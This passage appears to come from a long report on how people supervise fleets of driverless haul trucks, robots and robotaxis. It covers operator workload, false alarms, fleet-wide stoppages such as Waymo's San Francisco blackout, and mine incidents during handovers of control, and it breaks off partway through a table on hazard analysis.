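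Twelve people then guided twelve robots through a video-game maze with hazards and health packs. They scored significantly higher when the software chose the robot than when they chose for themselves. They also rated the task easier, at 4.5 out of 7 for ease compared with 2.9. In a pilot study, the software only highlighted its suggestion, but people tended to find this confusing and preferred the automatic switch.

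The software copies a supervisor's choices and can be no better than they are, so if the supervisor neglects one type of fault, the software will too. Having the software choose the next robot also doesn't save the time the supervisor needs to understand that robot's situation. Olsen and Goodrich warn that it may even add to that time, since the supervisor doesn't know why the software chose that robot.

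A remote supervisor can reach every robot equally easily, but a supervisor on foot has to consider distance. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) describes software that plans a supervisor's route among small field robots that get stuck on weeds and fallen plants between crop rows. The software gives each stuck robot a reward, equal to the extra distance it is expected to travel if freed, and each leg of the route a penalty based on walking time. It finds the route with the highest total reward minus penalties, sends the supervisor to the first robot on it, and recalculates at every step. It also favours robots that still have a long way to go, because the job ends only when the last one finishes.

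They tested the planner on a simulated farm with five patterns of weeds, three fleet sizes and three levels of reliability, running each combination ten times. The planner finished sooner than all four simpler rules, but only slightly sooner than the best of them. With six robots, it took 906 time steps at the lowest reliability, about 2.5% fewer than the 929 needed when the supervisor always went to the nearest stuck robot. At the highest reliability, it took 626 steps, about 5% fewer than the 660 needed under the best simpler rule.

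The choice of simple rule mattered more. At the lowest reliability, going to the robot with the best immediate reward minus cost took 1,190 steps, 28% more than going to the nearest robot. The nearest-robot rule is a sensible default for a farm without planning software.

The supervisor was away from the control centre for 893 of the planner's 906 steps, or almost 99% of the time. Visiting the robots in a better order saved some walking, but six unreliable robots were still too many for one person. The robots also waited longer for help than under the nearest-robot rule, because the planner sometimes delayed helping one to save time later. The planner also needs an estimate of how likely a robot is to get stuck in each part of the field, which a farmer may not have.

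The calculation is harder for a team of operators who share a fleet. If each of 20 robots can be in any of 10 states, the fleet has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to plan for one by one. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) avoid this with an index policy, which calculates one number for each robot in each state, or only 200 numbers for 20 different robots.

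In the paper's running example, robots deliver packages across a city. At each waypoint, a robot can work autonomously or have an operator drive it, and each operator can drive only one robot at a time. Each robot has a Whittle index, which is the penalty on operator time at which helping the robot would be exactly as good as leaving it alone. If there are three operators, they help the three robots with the highest indices.

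When only the next task matters, a robot's index is the gain from helping it. In an invented example, robot A has a 20% chance of succeeding alone and 25% with an operator, while robot B has 60% alone and 95% with an operator. The operator should help robot B, even though robot A is more likely to fail, because the gain is 35 percentage points instead of 5. The robot with the broken wheel has an index of zero, because helping it gains nothing, so it doesn't take priority.

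The method requires a condition called indexability, which means that if a robot is not worth helping at a given penalty for using operator time, raising the penalty never makes it worth helping. Dahiya and colleagues establish when this holds for two practical types of robot behaviour, and they tested the policy in simulations. They assume that all operators are equally good, which would not be true at a mine with trainees on shift.

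None of these experiments involved mine controllers or remote warehouse workers. A mine would also have to rank trucks by what they block, because one that stops on a ramp can hold up ten others. Scores that treat every machine separately would rank that truck too low.

### Learning from each call

Besides ordering calls better, a fleet can reduce their number by learning from the supervisor's corrections. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied fleets in which all the robots share one control program. When a person takes over a robot, the software records the robot's sensor readings and the person's actions, adds them to the training data and retrains the program. Correcting one robot can therefore prevent the same call from all the others.

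Their measure of success is return on human effort. For M people and N robots, it is the expected value of

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments, the reward was the number of completed tasks, and human time was measured in hundreds of time steps. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 2,000 tasks and use 400 units of human time, the return is about 0.5. If they later complete the same number with 200 units, the return rises to about 1.0. Fan-out treats the robots' neglect time as fixed, but this measure shows whether they are learning to need less help. It has no separate penalty for a dangerous failure, so a mine would have to add one.

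The software gives each robot a priority for human help. In the best-performing version, stuck robots come first, followed by those whose program is uncertain what to do and those likely to get stuck soon. At the beginning, though, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because the program learns more from watching a person steer a robot through a difficult moment than from having one freed that will soon fail again. That may be a good strategy in a laboratory, but a mine could hardly leave trucks blocking its roads while the program learned.

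Hoque and colleagues ran 100 simulated robots with ten supervisors, which were fully trained programs rather than people, on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The best version of their method completed each task the most times, with a return on human effort up to 8.8 times that of the methods they compared it with. In the cube task, it needed more resets than those methods, perhaps because robots that could not yet do the task failed again after being freed.

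In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed a block to a target. The same version performed best again, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that when two pushes are equally good, a person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, which makes the program appear uncertain even though it needs no help. Hoque and colleagues also assumed that people have perfect situation awareness and can switch between robots instantly, so they left out much of the interaction time that limits fan-out.

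*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) follows up on the problem of supervisors who handle the same situation differently. If half the demonstrations go left round an obstacle and half go right, a program that averages them will steer the robot straight at it. The *IIFL* program instead scores every possible action, so left and right can both score well. To measure uncertainty, the researchers train two copies of the program on different samples of the data and compare their scores. The robot can carry on if both copies give left and right high scores, but it may need a person if the copies give high scores to different actions.

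In a simulation of 100 robots, with supervisors that followed four different strategies for stacking cubes, the new method completed an average of 26.7 tasks, compared with 7.0 for the earlier one. In a physical test with four robots and two people, the new method's return on human effort was 4.5 times higher than that of the comparison methods, though it needed more computing.

These results are from 2022 and 2023, and the programs started from small sets of demonstrations. A robot that starts out more capable has less room to improve, so today's fleets are unlikely to improve by the same multiples. Deere already uses a simpler form of the principle commercially, training its software on the images that triggered its tractors' stops.

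As the software learns, fan-out may rise less than the fall in calls suggests. Suppose half the trucks' calls take 1 minute and half take 3, for an average of 2. If the software learns to handle all the 1-minute calls, neglect time doubles to 120 minutes, but the remaining calls take 3 minutes each. Fan-out rises from 31 to 41, not to the 61 it would reach if calls still averaged 2 minutes. If a mine doubled each controller's trucks because calls had halved, each controller would get about as many calls as before, but every call would take 3 minutes. The mine should therefore time the calls again after a software update before changing staffing.

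## What happens when calls come too often or all at once?

A supervisor who gets too many false calls may start to answer them slowly or carelessly, and one who gets 25 calls in the same minute cannot answer most of them promptly. The steady-state queueing model leaves out both problems.

### When most calls are false

Most safety alarms are false because their thresholds are set low, as they are for a cautious truck's stops. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who often hear false alarms can lose trust in the system, react more slowly and respond less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

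In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often students responded to alarms while working on a task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which are real will, on average, miss three-quarters of the real ones.

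Much of the evidence from real workplaces comes from hospitals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false and nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignored alarms or turned them off. The share of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as false, and *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% were false.

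Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for a 2015 study. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but a nurse with a very sick patient may have both more alarms and less time to answer them.

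Experiments with drivers are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less as false alarms increased, while others found little difference. There is probably no single false-alarm rate at which people stop responding.

A controller can't simply ignore a stopped truck as someone might ignore a hospital alarm, because the truck stays stopped until somebody deals with it. The bigger danger is that the controller will quickly approve a call without looking properly, though none of these studies tested that directly. With the times assumed earlier, a controller with 25 trucks gets about 23 calls an hour, or 270 in a 12-hour shift. If one call in 1,000 involves a real hazard, the controller will see one roughly every four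 shifts, after approving hundreds of calls about harmless objects such as tumbleweeds.

Airport screeners face a similar problem, because hardly any bags contain weapons. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A mine could test its controllers with recorded pictures of real obstacles, although each test would add to their workload.

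### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have set limits on alarms for decades. A standard reference is *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits from the 1999 guidelines. An operator should get fewer than one alarm every ten minutes. Two in that time are manageable, and five are likely to be too many. In the first ten minutes after something goes wrong, fewer than ten alarms are manageable and more than 20 are "hard to cope with".

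Real plants often exceed these limits. The Energy Institute (2011), a professional body, compared EEMUA's recommendations with actual rates.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

The power-industry peak works out to one alarm every 1.7 seconds. Chemical Processing also cites a study of 37 operator consoles where the average was only 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation.

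The controller with 25 trucks gets nearly four calls every ten minutes, about twice the manageable rate. To bring that down to two, each truck would have to run about two hours between calls instead of one. Emerson, which sells industrial control systems, gives a typical action limit of three alarms every ten minutes, so a plant using that limit would already be trying to reduce the controller's load.

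These limits are only a rough guide for machine supervisors, because how long each call takes and what else the person has to do matter as much as the number of calls. A plant operator may have to diagnose each alarm while running the rest of the process. A remote warehouse worker who selects an item in a picture every five seconds answers 120 calls in ten minutes, but has no other job to interrupt.

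### What mine controllers say about the work

The controller who described the job as "constant just churn" also called it "relentless" in an interview for Pascoe's PhD thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). The controller explained that on a manned site, 40 truck drivers could think for themselves. The thesis covers one mine, but an experienced Australian trainer also told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that "burn-out is a big thing" for controllers.

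Controllers take calls from people as well as from the trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched a controller receive a second radio call while still entering the first caller's request into the software. The controller had to ask the second caller to repeat the message. People in the pit cannot see whether the controller is already busy with a phone call, a visitor or another radio channel.

The most detailed account is *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021). Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four companies in Australia over six years, and informally interviewed more than 100 people from mines, suppliers and educational organisations. She also worked as a controller for five months. Controllers in mine-site control rooms often worked beyond their 12-hour shifts. It was not uncommon for one to go six hours without a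 break, even to use the toilet, and some had no break all shift.

Chirgwin asked 50 controllers about their health, and 38 reported problems such as migraines, weight gain and lack of sleep. She does not claim that the job caused them, and she had no comparison group. Some of the rooms also ran trucks with drivers, so automation cannot explain all the long hours. But several controllers who had done both jobs said that automation had increased their workload, though they had expected it to fall. Most still said they liked the work.

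Some employers tried providing sleep pods, but several controllers still fell asleep at their desks, and Chirgwin never saw a controller take a fatigue break outside the meal break. Companies also created the builder's job, which took over some of the controllers' radio calls. At the site where Chirgwin worked twice, the workload had still grown by her second visit, because the fleet was larger and controllers also had to run manned trucks.

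Moving controllers to a city made breaks somewhat easier to take. But many then commuted more than half an hour each way, and most drove home after a 12-hour shift.

Sleep pods are of little use if nobody can take over the trucks. If each controller needs an hour of breaks in a 12-hour shift, one relief controller can cover 11 others and still take an hour off. That adds 9% to the staff of a large centre, but a site with only one controller on shift would need a second. Trained controllers are scarce, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a vicious cycle in which the shortage leads to heavy workloads and burn-out, which makes the shortage worse.

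Chirgwin's observations date from 2021 or earlier, so they cannot show what the hours are like now. Haight and Burgess-Limerick still described burn-out as a problem in 2023, but they relied partly on her work and did not measure hours themselves.

### When 25 trucks stop together

A network outage, a storm or a software fault can stop a whole fleet. If n trucks stop at once and one controller needs r minutes for each, the first gets help immediately, the last waits (n − 1)r minutes, and the average wait is half that. For 25 trucks at 2 minutes each, the last waits 48 minutes and the average is 24.

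Adding the two minutes of help for each truck, the fleet loses

rn(n + 1)/2 = 2 × 25 × 26/2 = 650 truck-minutes.

If all 25 trucks stopped at once, the fleet would lose 650 truck-minutes, or 6,500 tonnes of haulage at the earlier assumed rate of ten tonnes a minute. In the steady-state queue, 25 separate stops would lose about 160 truck-minutes. A 50-truck fleet with one controller would lose 2,550 truck-minutes in a simultaneous stop, almost four times as much as the 25-truck fleet, because twice as many trucks would each wait almost twice as long on average.

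Full recovery takes longer than 50 minutes if the restarted trucks keep making their usual calls. The controller restarts a truck every two minutes, while each running truck stops again about once an hour. If the controller treats all calls alike, the number of trucks running after t minutes is roughly 30(1 − e^(−t/60)). After 50 minutes, about 17 trucks are running and eight are still stopped.

Twenty-five stops in one minute also exceed EEMUA's "hard to cope with" level by themselves. If the network caused the stops, the controller will be trying to find the fault while answering radio calls from the pit. MSHRAC says research is still needed on how control rooms should change from normal to emergency conditions.

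### The San Francisco power cut

Mines do not publish enough detail to check this arithmetic against a real surge, but one at a robotaxi fleet is well documented. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car may send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer.

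Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

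Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the area affected by the power cut, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion caused by the power cut, so it overstates the number caused by slow answers to the cars' calls.

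The surge also disrupted emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The surge had therefore also backed up the hotline that the city needed to report these problems.

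Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not move the cars that were already stuck, and Waymo chose to let passengers finish their trips.

The length of the queue is harder to explain. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If the numbers in December were similar, all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 6 p.m., and each needed a one-minute check, the checks would have kept only about 19 workers busy on average. Either the requests were heavily concentrated after 5 p.m., or each took much longer than a minute, or Waymo assigned them poorly.

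Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen companies with inadequate systems for ranking and assigning requests, and he thinks this can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Robotaxis were also blocking one another, so some had to move before others could. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

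Waymo has not published how many requests there were, how long they waited for an answer or how many its workers refused. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often their remote workers step in. Outsiders therefore can't tell which explanation is right.

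Waymo says that an alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo also told a March 2026 hearing about a new system for prioritising problems and extra training for its hotline staff.

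A blackout map would not have prevented two later stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). On 18 November, cars got stuck on flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Having fewer cars on the road probably limited this second stoppage.

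### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares ways of handling the 25-truck stop, assuming that each truck needs two minutes of a controller's time and no new calls come in.

| Response | Longest stop (minutes) | Truck-minutes lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller, one truck at a time | 50 | 650 | Lost haulage |
| Two controllers | 26 | 338 | One extra person |
| Five controllers | 10 | 150 | Four extra people |
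| One five-minute check, then a group restart | 5 | 125 | One mistake affects every truck |
| Twenty trucks restart by themselves, one controller clears five | 10 | 30 | No human check on the 20 |

One controller handling grouped calls gets better results than five controllers working separately. If software recognises that all 25 trucks stopped because of the same network fault, it can show one call instead of 25. But the trucks may be in different surroundings, and one might have a mechanic beside it, as in the near miss that followed the failure of a communications trailer. A group restart should leave out any truck with people nearby or a second fault, and the controller needs to be able to see which trucks the software has grouped.

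Software can also hide repeated calls, but this is riskier. *Principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes filtering, which makes an alarm unavailable to the operator, from shelving, which moves it to a separate list. When a truck keeps reporting the same fault, shelving is safer because the controller can still find the call if the situation changes.

If the calls do not share a cause, the order in which they are answered matters. Calls that involve danger to people should come first. Among the rest, the total delay is lowest if the controller starts with the highest value of c/r, where c is the number of machines each stop holds up, including the stopped one, and r is the time needed to fix it. A truck that blocks ten others and needs ten minutes scores 1.1, while one that blocks nobody and needs two minutes scores 0.5. Helping the blocking truck first adds ten truck-minutes of waiting,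 compared with 22 if the other truck is helped first. To calculate this, the software needs data on which machines are blocking others, and on blocked outsiders such as ambulances, which do not appear in the fleet's own data.

Letting machines handle common cases themselves eliminates those calls. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution when it was much smaller. The strongest evidence for dropping a check would be that remote workers almost never refuse a request and that their few refusals were unnecessary. If they rightly refuse one request in 1,000, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would let about seven cars proceed when they should have waited. Every car runs the same software, so an error could repeat across the fleet.

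Reserve staff are expensive because they are rarely needed. A remote centre can share them between mines, and the centres Chirgwin observed each served at least six sites. Four spare controllers could raise any one mine's team from one to five. Sharing fails if a storm hits several mines at once, and a reserve who does not know the site will take longer over each call. Office staff with controller training could act as reserves if they practised regularly. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked for something similar at the San Francisco hearing, saying that Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies".

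Extra staff cannot help if the radio link fails, because they cannot reach the machines. The machines then depend entirely on their safe state. Smith makes this point about the power cut, noting that a wider communications failure would have left the cars without remote assistance. He has argued for years that stopping in a live traffic lane should not be good enough, and during the outage Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park.

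A haul truck could similarly reserve enough road to reach the next passing bay, so it would already have permission to go there if the network failed. In the earlier cost example, a stop on an open road cost a tenth as much as one that blocked a ramp. But the truck would have to keep moving without up-to-date information about other vehicles, so the stretch should be short and closed to everyone else. The mine would also need to build the bays and give up some road capacity. If the truck's brakes or position data were faulty, it would still have to stop where it was.

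Some surges can be predicted. A mine that expects a storm can park part of its fleet in advance, as Waymo did in November 2026, but it will lose some haulage even if the storm misses. San Francisco has asked California to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. A mine could run a similar exercise by simulating a full network outage on a quiet shift and timing how long the controllers take to restart every truck.

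## What goes wrong when control changes hands?

Mines with driverless trucks generally report fewer incidents per hour than mines with drivers. But several of the most alarming incidents with driverless trucks happened when a truck restarted, a person took it over, or a controller gave it an order that people nearby did not know about.

### How safe are driverless trucks overall?

By the companies' own figures, automated sites have far fewer near misses and collisions than manual ones. Rio Tinto's driverless sites had 0.27 near misses per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its manual sites, though the sites' locations may explain part of the gap. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also quote BHP's 2022 statement that its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collisions than its non-autonomous mines.

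The reported fall at Jimblebar, from 590 to 51 incidents per million hours, is hard to reconcile with the five-year averages that Pascoe and colleagues give, the lower of which is 866. If the mine's yearly rate started at 590 and ended at 51, it would have had to average about 1,230 over the three years in between to produce even that lower figure, and such a steep rise is unlikely in the middle of a reported fall.

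Automation does remove some dangers. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) counts 25 collisions or unplanned movements of heavy machines in the first eight months of 2023 whose incident reports mentioned a microsleep. Four-fifths of the workers involved were driving dump trucks. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp in Western Australia, and an exploding tyre damaged the engine and the cab, where a driver could have been badly hurt.

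None of these comparisons isolates handovers, which take up a tiny share of a truck's working time. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.27 near misses per million truck hours happen during manual recoveries, and that each truck needs one 15-minute recovery every 100 hours. A million truck hours would then include 10,000 recoveries, or 2,500 hours of recovery work, and the near-miss rate during that work would be 40 per million hours. That is more than 14 times Rio Tinto's rate for manual trucks, even though the fleet's overall rate is a tenth of the manual one. Nobody has published the real figures, so recovery could be much safer than this or even more dangerous.

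### The trucks that drove off during a recovery

After a communications trailer failed in Western Australia on 29 December 2019, a wrong diagnosis led to a near miss. Staff thought two stopped trucks had lost communications and sent two operators to drive them away. According to WorkSafe WA, the trucks' own links were working, and they had stopped to keep clear of the safety bubbles around other vehicles that had lost contact.

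| Event | What staff believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The trucks stop | The trucks have lost communications | Vehicles near them have lost communications |
| Staff start deactivating the nearby vehicles | No driverless truck can resume work | The trucks will resume once the last bubble disappears |
| The operators walk up to the trucks | The trucks will stay where they are | Both trucks are in exception mode, which can end without warning to the control room's staff or the crew |
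| Staff deactivate the last vehicle | This is a safe part of the recovery | It removes the only thing holding the trucks still |

Once the last bubble had gone, the trucks returned to autonomous mode, resumed their last command, and drove off as the operators were about to board.

The trucks should have been in suspended mode before anyone approached them. Lights on the outside of each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not check them. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communication problems may have made staff less alert to the danger. A stationary truck looks safe, whatever colour its light is, to a crew that has recovered many trucks without any of them moving.

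The regulator told mines to define the states in which people can approach a truck and to make them recognisable in the field. It also called for better training, a risk assessment wherever staff can override a safety control, and more robust networks. These measures are sensible, but most rely on somebody following a procedure at a busy moment. Finally, it suggested that mines consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle. This would protect people better because nobody would have to board the truck, but it needs a working radio link, which a crew may not have.

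### When a truck restarts by itself

A similar restart damaged an excavator at a Queensland coal mine in August 2023. Communications failed across an area where driverless trucks were working, and the excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned as the operator was walking back. A truck already in position to be loaded began reversing towards the excavator, and the operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. The truck hit the excavator and damaged a hydraulic cylinder, but nobody was hurt.

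The *Australia's Mining Monthly* article *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* identifies the mine as Goonyella and the machine as a Caterpillar truck in autonomous mode. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. The miners' union called the incident a failure of the safety systems. Both could be right, because the truck may have restarted as designed and the mine may have had no reliable way to keep people clear first.

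At an assumed 5 km/h, a truck 20 metres away would arrive in about 14 seconds, leaving the operator hardly enough time to climb into a cab and lift a boom. The inspectorate asks mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart, whether controllers must first speak to every operator in the area, and whether excavators could detect an empty operator's seat.

Speaking to the operators would cause a fairly short delay. If a mine has five excavators and each radio call takes 30 seconds (assumed figures), the calls take two and a half minutes. With 25 trucks waiting, the mine loses about 63 truck-minutes, or some 625 tonnes of haulage at the earlier assumed rate. The seat sensor would be quicker and would still work if a controller forgot a call, but it would not protect a mechanic standing behind the excavator.

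The cause of a collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia is less clear. On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck reversed into a parked one. According to a press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the driverless truck had stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected the parked truck and it stayed still, but then reversed. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* adds that the driverless truck's back corner smashed into the parked truck's cab.

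The outage alone cannot explain why this truck moved, since a truck without a connection is supposed to stay still. The software may have dropped the obstacle from its records, or somebody may have dismissed it remotely, but the public accounts do not settle the matter. Burton (2019), in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, quotes the company's chief executive, who denied that the autonomous system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree and think there was clearly some kind of communications error. The company also said that nobody had been at risk. That may be true of that night, but a recovery driver would sit in the cab of a parked truck.

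A mine could prevent automatic restarts by latching every stop, so that the truck stays still until a person releases it, even if the cause has gone. But this would give the controllers many more calls. Suppose each of 25 trucks makes three short stops an hour for passing vehicles, on top of its one call for help, and each release takes two minutes. The controllers would have 100 calls an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which would keep more than three people fully busy.

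A more practical rule would latch only the stops that are likely to bring people near the truck. A truck that paused for a grader could restart by itself, but one that stopped during a network failure, or was waiting for a recovery crew, would need a person to restart it. The crew should be able to set the latch from the ground, since the control room may not know they have arrived.

### Who is driving?

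In the Western Australian ramp collision of October 2018, a worker took manual control of a stopped truck before the rest of the fleet could detect the change. The worker started the truck and drove it up the ramp while other trucks were passing it in a single lane. Its site awareness system, which broadcasts its position to other vehicles, took some time to start, so the truck coming up behind received no information about it. The driver could not see that truck from the cab, and nothing in the cab showed that the broadcast had not begun.

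The collision followed from that delay. At an assumed 20 km/h, the passing truck would have covered 167 metres while the system took an assumed 30 seconds to start. A driver who looked and saw an empty road might still have pulled out in front of it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that all the components functioned as intended.

Engineers could prevent this by keeping the truck's brakes on until the control system confirms that it is receiving the truck's position. The mine could also close the passing lane during a recovery. A brake interlock is more reliable than an instruction to wait, but it needs a manual override in case the radio has failed, and the override would bring back some of the original risk.

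A person can also take control without meaning to. In June 2014, a "check driver" riding in a driverless truck to calibrate it apparently switched it into manual mode by accident. Fifteen seconds later, the truck drove up a bank of earth. At an assumed 30 km/h, it would have travelled 125 metres with nobody deliberately steering it. Nobody was hurt, but a clear signal from the truck that the driver now had control might have prevented the accident.

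Accidental and misunderstood mode changes are common in more ordinary machinery. When Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched American mine incidents, most of the 76 cases that mentioned automation involved somebody who had bumped a switch or did not know which mode a machine was in. The machines included conveyors, automatic doors and pallet-stacking equipment, and some workers broke arms or legs. One welder burned both eyes because a colleague had adjusted his automatic welding shield without telling him.

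Taking over also requires skill. In February 2018, a worker inspecting and calibrating a driverless truck drove it a short distance and parked it, and the truck rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the worker may have lost some skill in manual driving, though this cannot be confirmed from the short summary. Somebody who drives a 300-tonne truck only when the automation stops gets little practice and often has to drive in an awkward place.

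Some accidents with automated trucks fall outside this group. AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* describes a Rio Tinto truck that moved while an electrician was working on it and crushed a parked vehicle. The truck had autonomous equipment but was in manual mode, and early accounts did not blame the automation.

In both Western Australian recovery cases, authority over the truck was divided. During the 2019 recovery, operators were boarding trucks that other staff could still set in motion by deactivating a vehicle. On the ramp, one person took control of a truck while the fleet's software continued to send other trucks past it. Pilots avoid divided authority with a spoken exchange in which one hands over the controls, the other confirms having them, and the first acknowledges. A mine could use the same exchange by radio, as long as the control system also blocks commands from anyone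 who has given up control.

### Orders that people in the pit do not know about

A controller can put someone in danger without touching a machine's controls. In the water-cart collision at Jimblebar on the night of 16 August 2014, the controller had told the truck to turn right and loop round to line up under an excavator's bucket. The water cart's driver recognised the truck's path too late to get out of the way and suffered minor injuries.

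WorkSafe WA found that staff had released the unmarked loop for use in the control system without telling drivers. The water cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time.

By the earlier braking formula, a truck at that speed needs about 14 metres to stop on a flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.45. If its brakes take a second to respond, it travels another 11 metres first. The truck therefore can't stop in time for an object that enters its path less than 25 metres ahead, even if the object then stays still. The water cart was moving, so the safe distance would have been longer.

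WorkSafe WA blames the mine's process for planning and assigning roads. A better process would stop the software from offering a new intersection to controllers until someone in the pit confirmed that the signs were in place. The mine would have to wait for that person whenever it moved an excavator, and people in a hurry might start confirming without checking.

Software also changes traffic routes without a controller. Pascoe and colleagues found that machines cleaning up around the excavators had the most incidents at Jimblebar. The trucks' lanes could switch from one side of an excavator to the other, and dozer operators who weren't watching their screens were surprised by a lane running through their work area. A dozer operator has to watch the blade and the ground, so a spoken warning before the lane moved would probably help more than another symbol on the screen.

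At Jimblebar, staff in light vehicles could virtually lock an area to keep driverless trucks out, but trucks drove in when staff forgot to lock it or did not press the button properly. In underground mines, a closed barrier does not show that the area behind it is empty. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report cases in which someone activated automated equipment in a closed-off area while people were at another working face inside it.

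People may disagree about who was exposed to danger even after an accident. According to Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025), a union at BHP's Escondida mine in Chile said that a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August 2025 and that another had overturned the week before. BHP replied that nobody was exposed in the shovel collision and that one of the incidents had happened in March. It also said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material is moved in the pit, but the union's leader pointed out that workers still maintain roads in the area. Neither account explains why the truck hit the shovel, so the collision cannot be counted among the failed restarts.

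### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A common way to analyse risk, used in failure mode and effects criticality analysis, is to list a system's parts, ask how each could fail, and estimate how likely and how serious the result would be. This works well for a burst hose or a dead sensor, but it can miss accidents that happen when the parts work as their designers intended, because the analysis starts from failures.

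The near miss involving the failed communications trailer happened after the trucks had stopped correctly, so an estimate of how often trucks fail to stop would not account for it. If a trailer failed once a year and the trucks then failed to stop once in every 10,000 failures (invented figures), the analysis would predict a runaway truck once in 10,000 years, and the mine might reasonably move on to a bigger problem. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe all the systems as functioning as designed. That isn't quite true of the trailer, which had failed, but the trucks' restart was certainly a normal function.

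System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts with events that must be prevented, such as a truck moving while someone is boarding it. Analysts draw a diagram of everyone and everything that can control the truck, with the commands they can give and the information they receive. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons a person or the software might make these errors, including being wrong about the truck's mode.

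Applied to the cases above, the method would examine ordinary commands:

| Command or action | When it is dangerous | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
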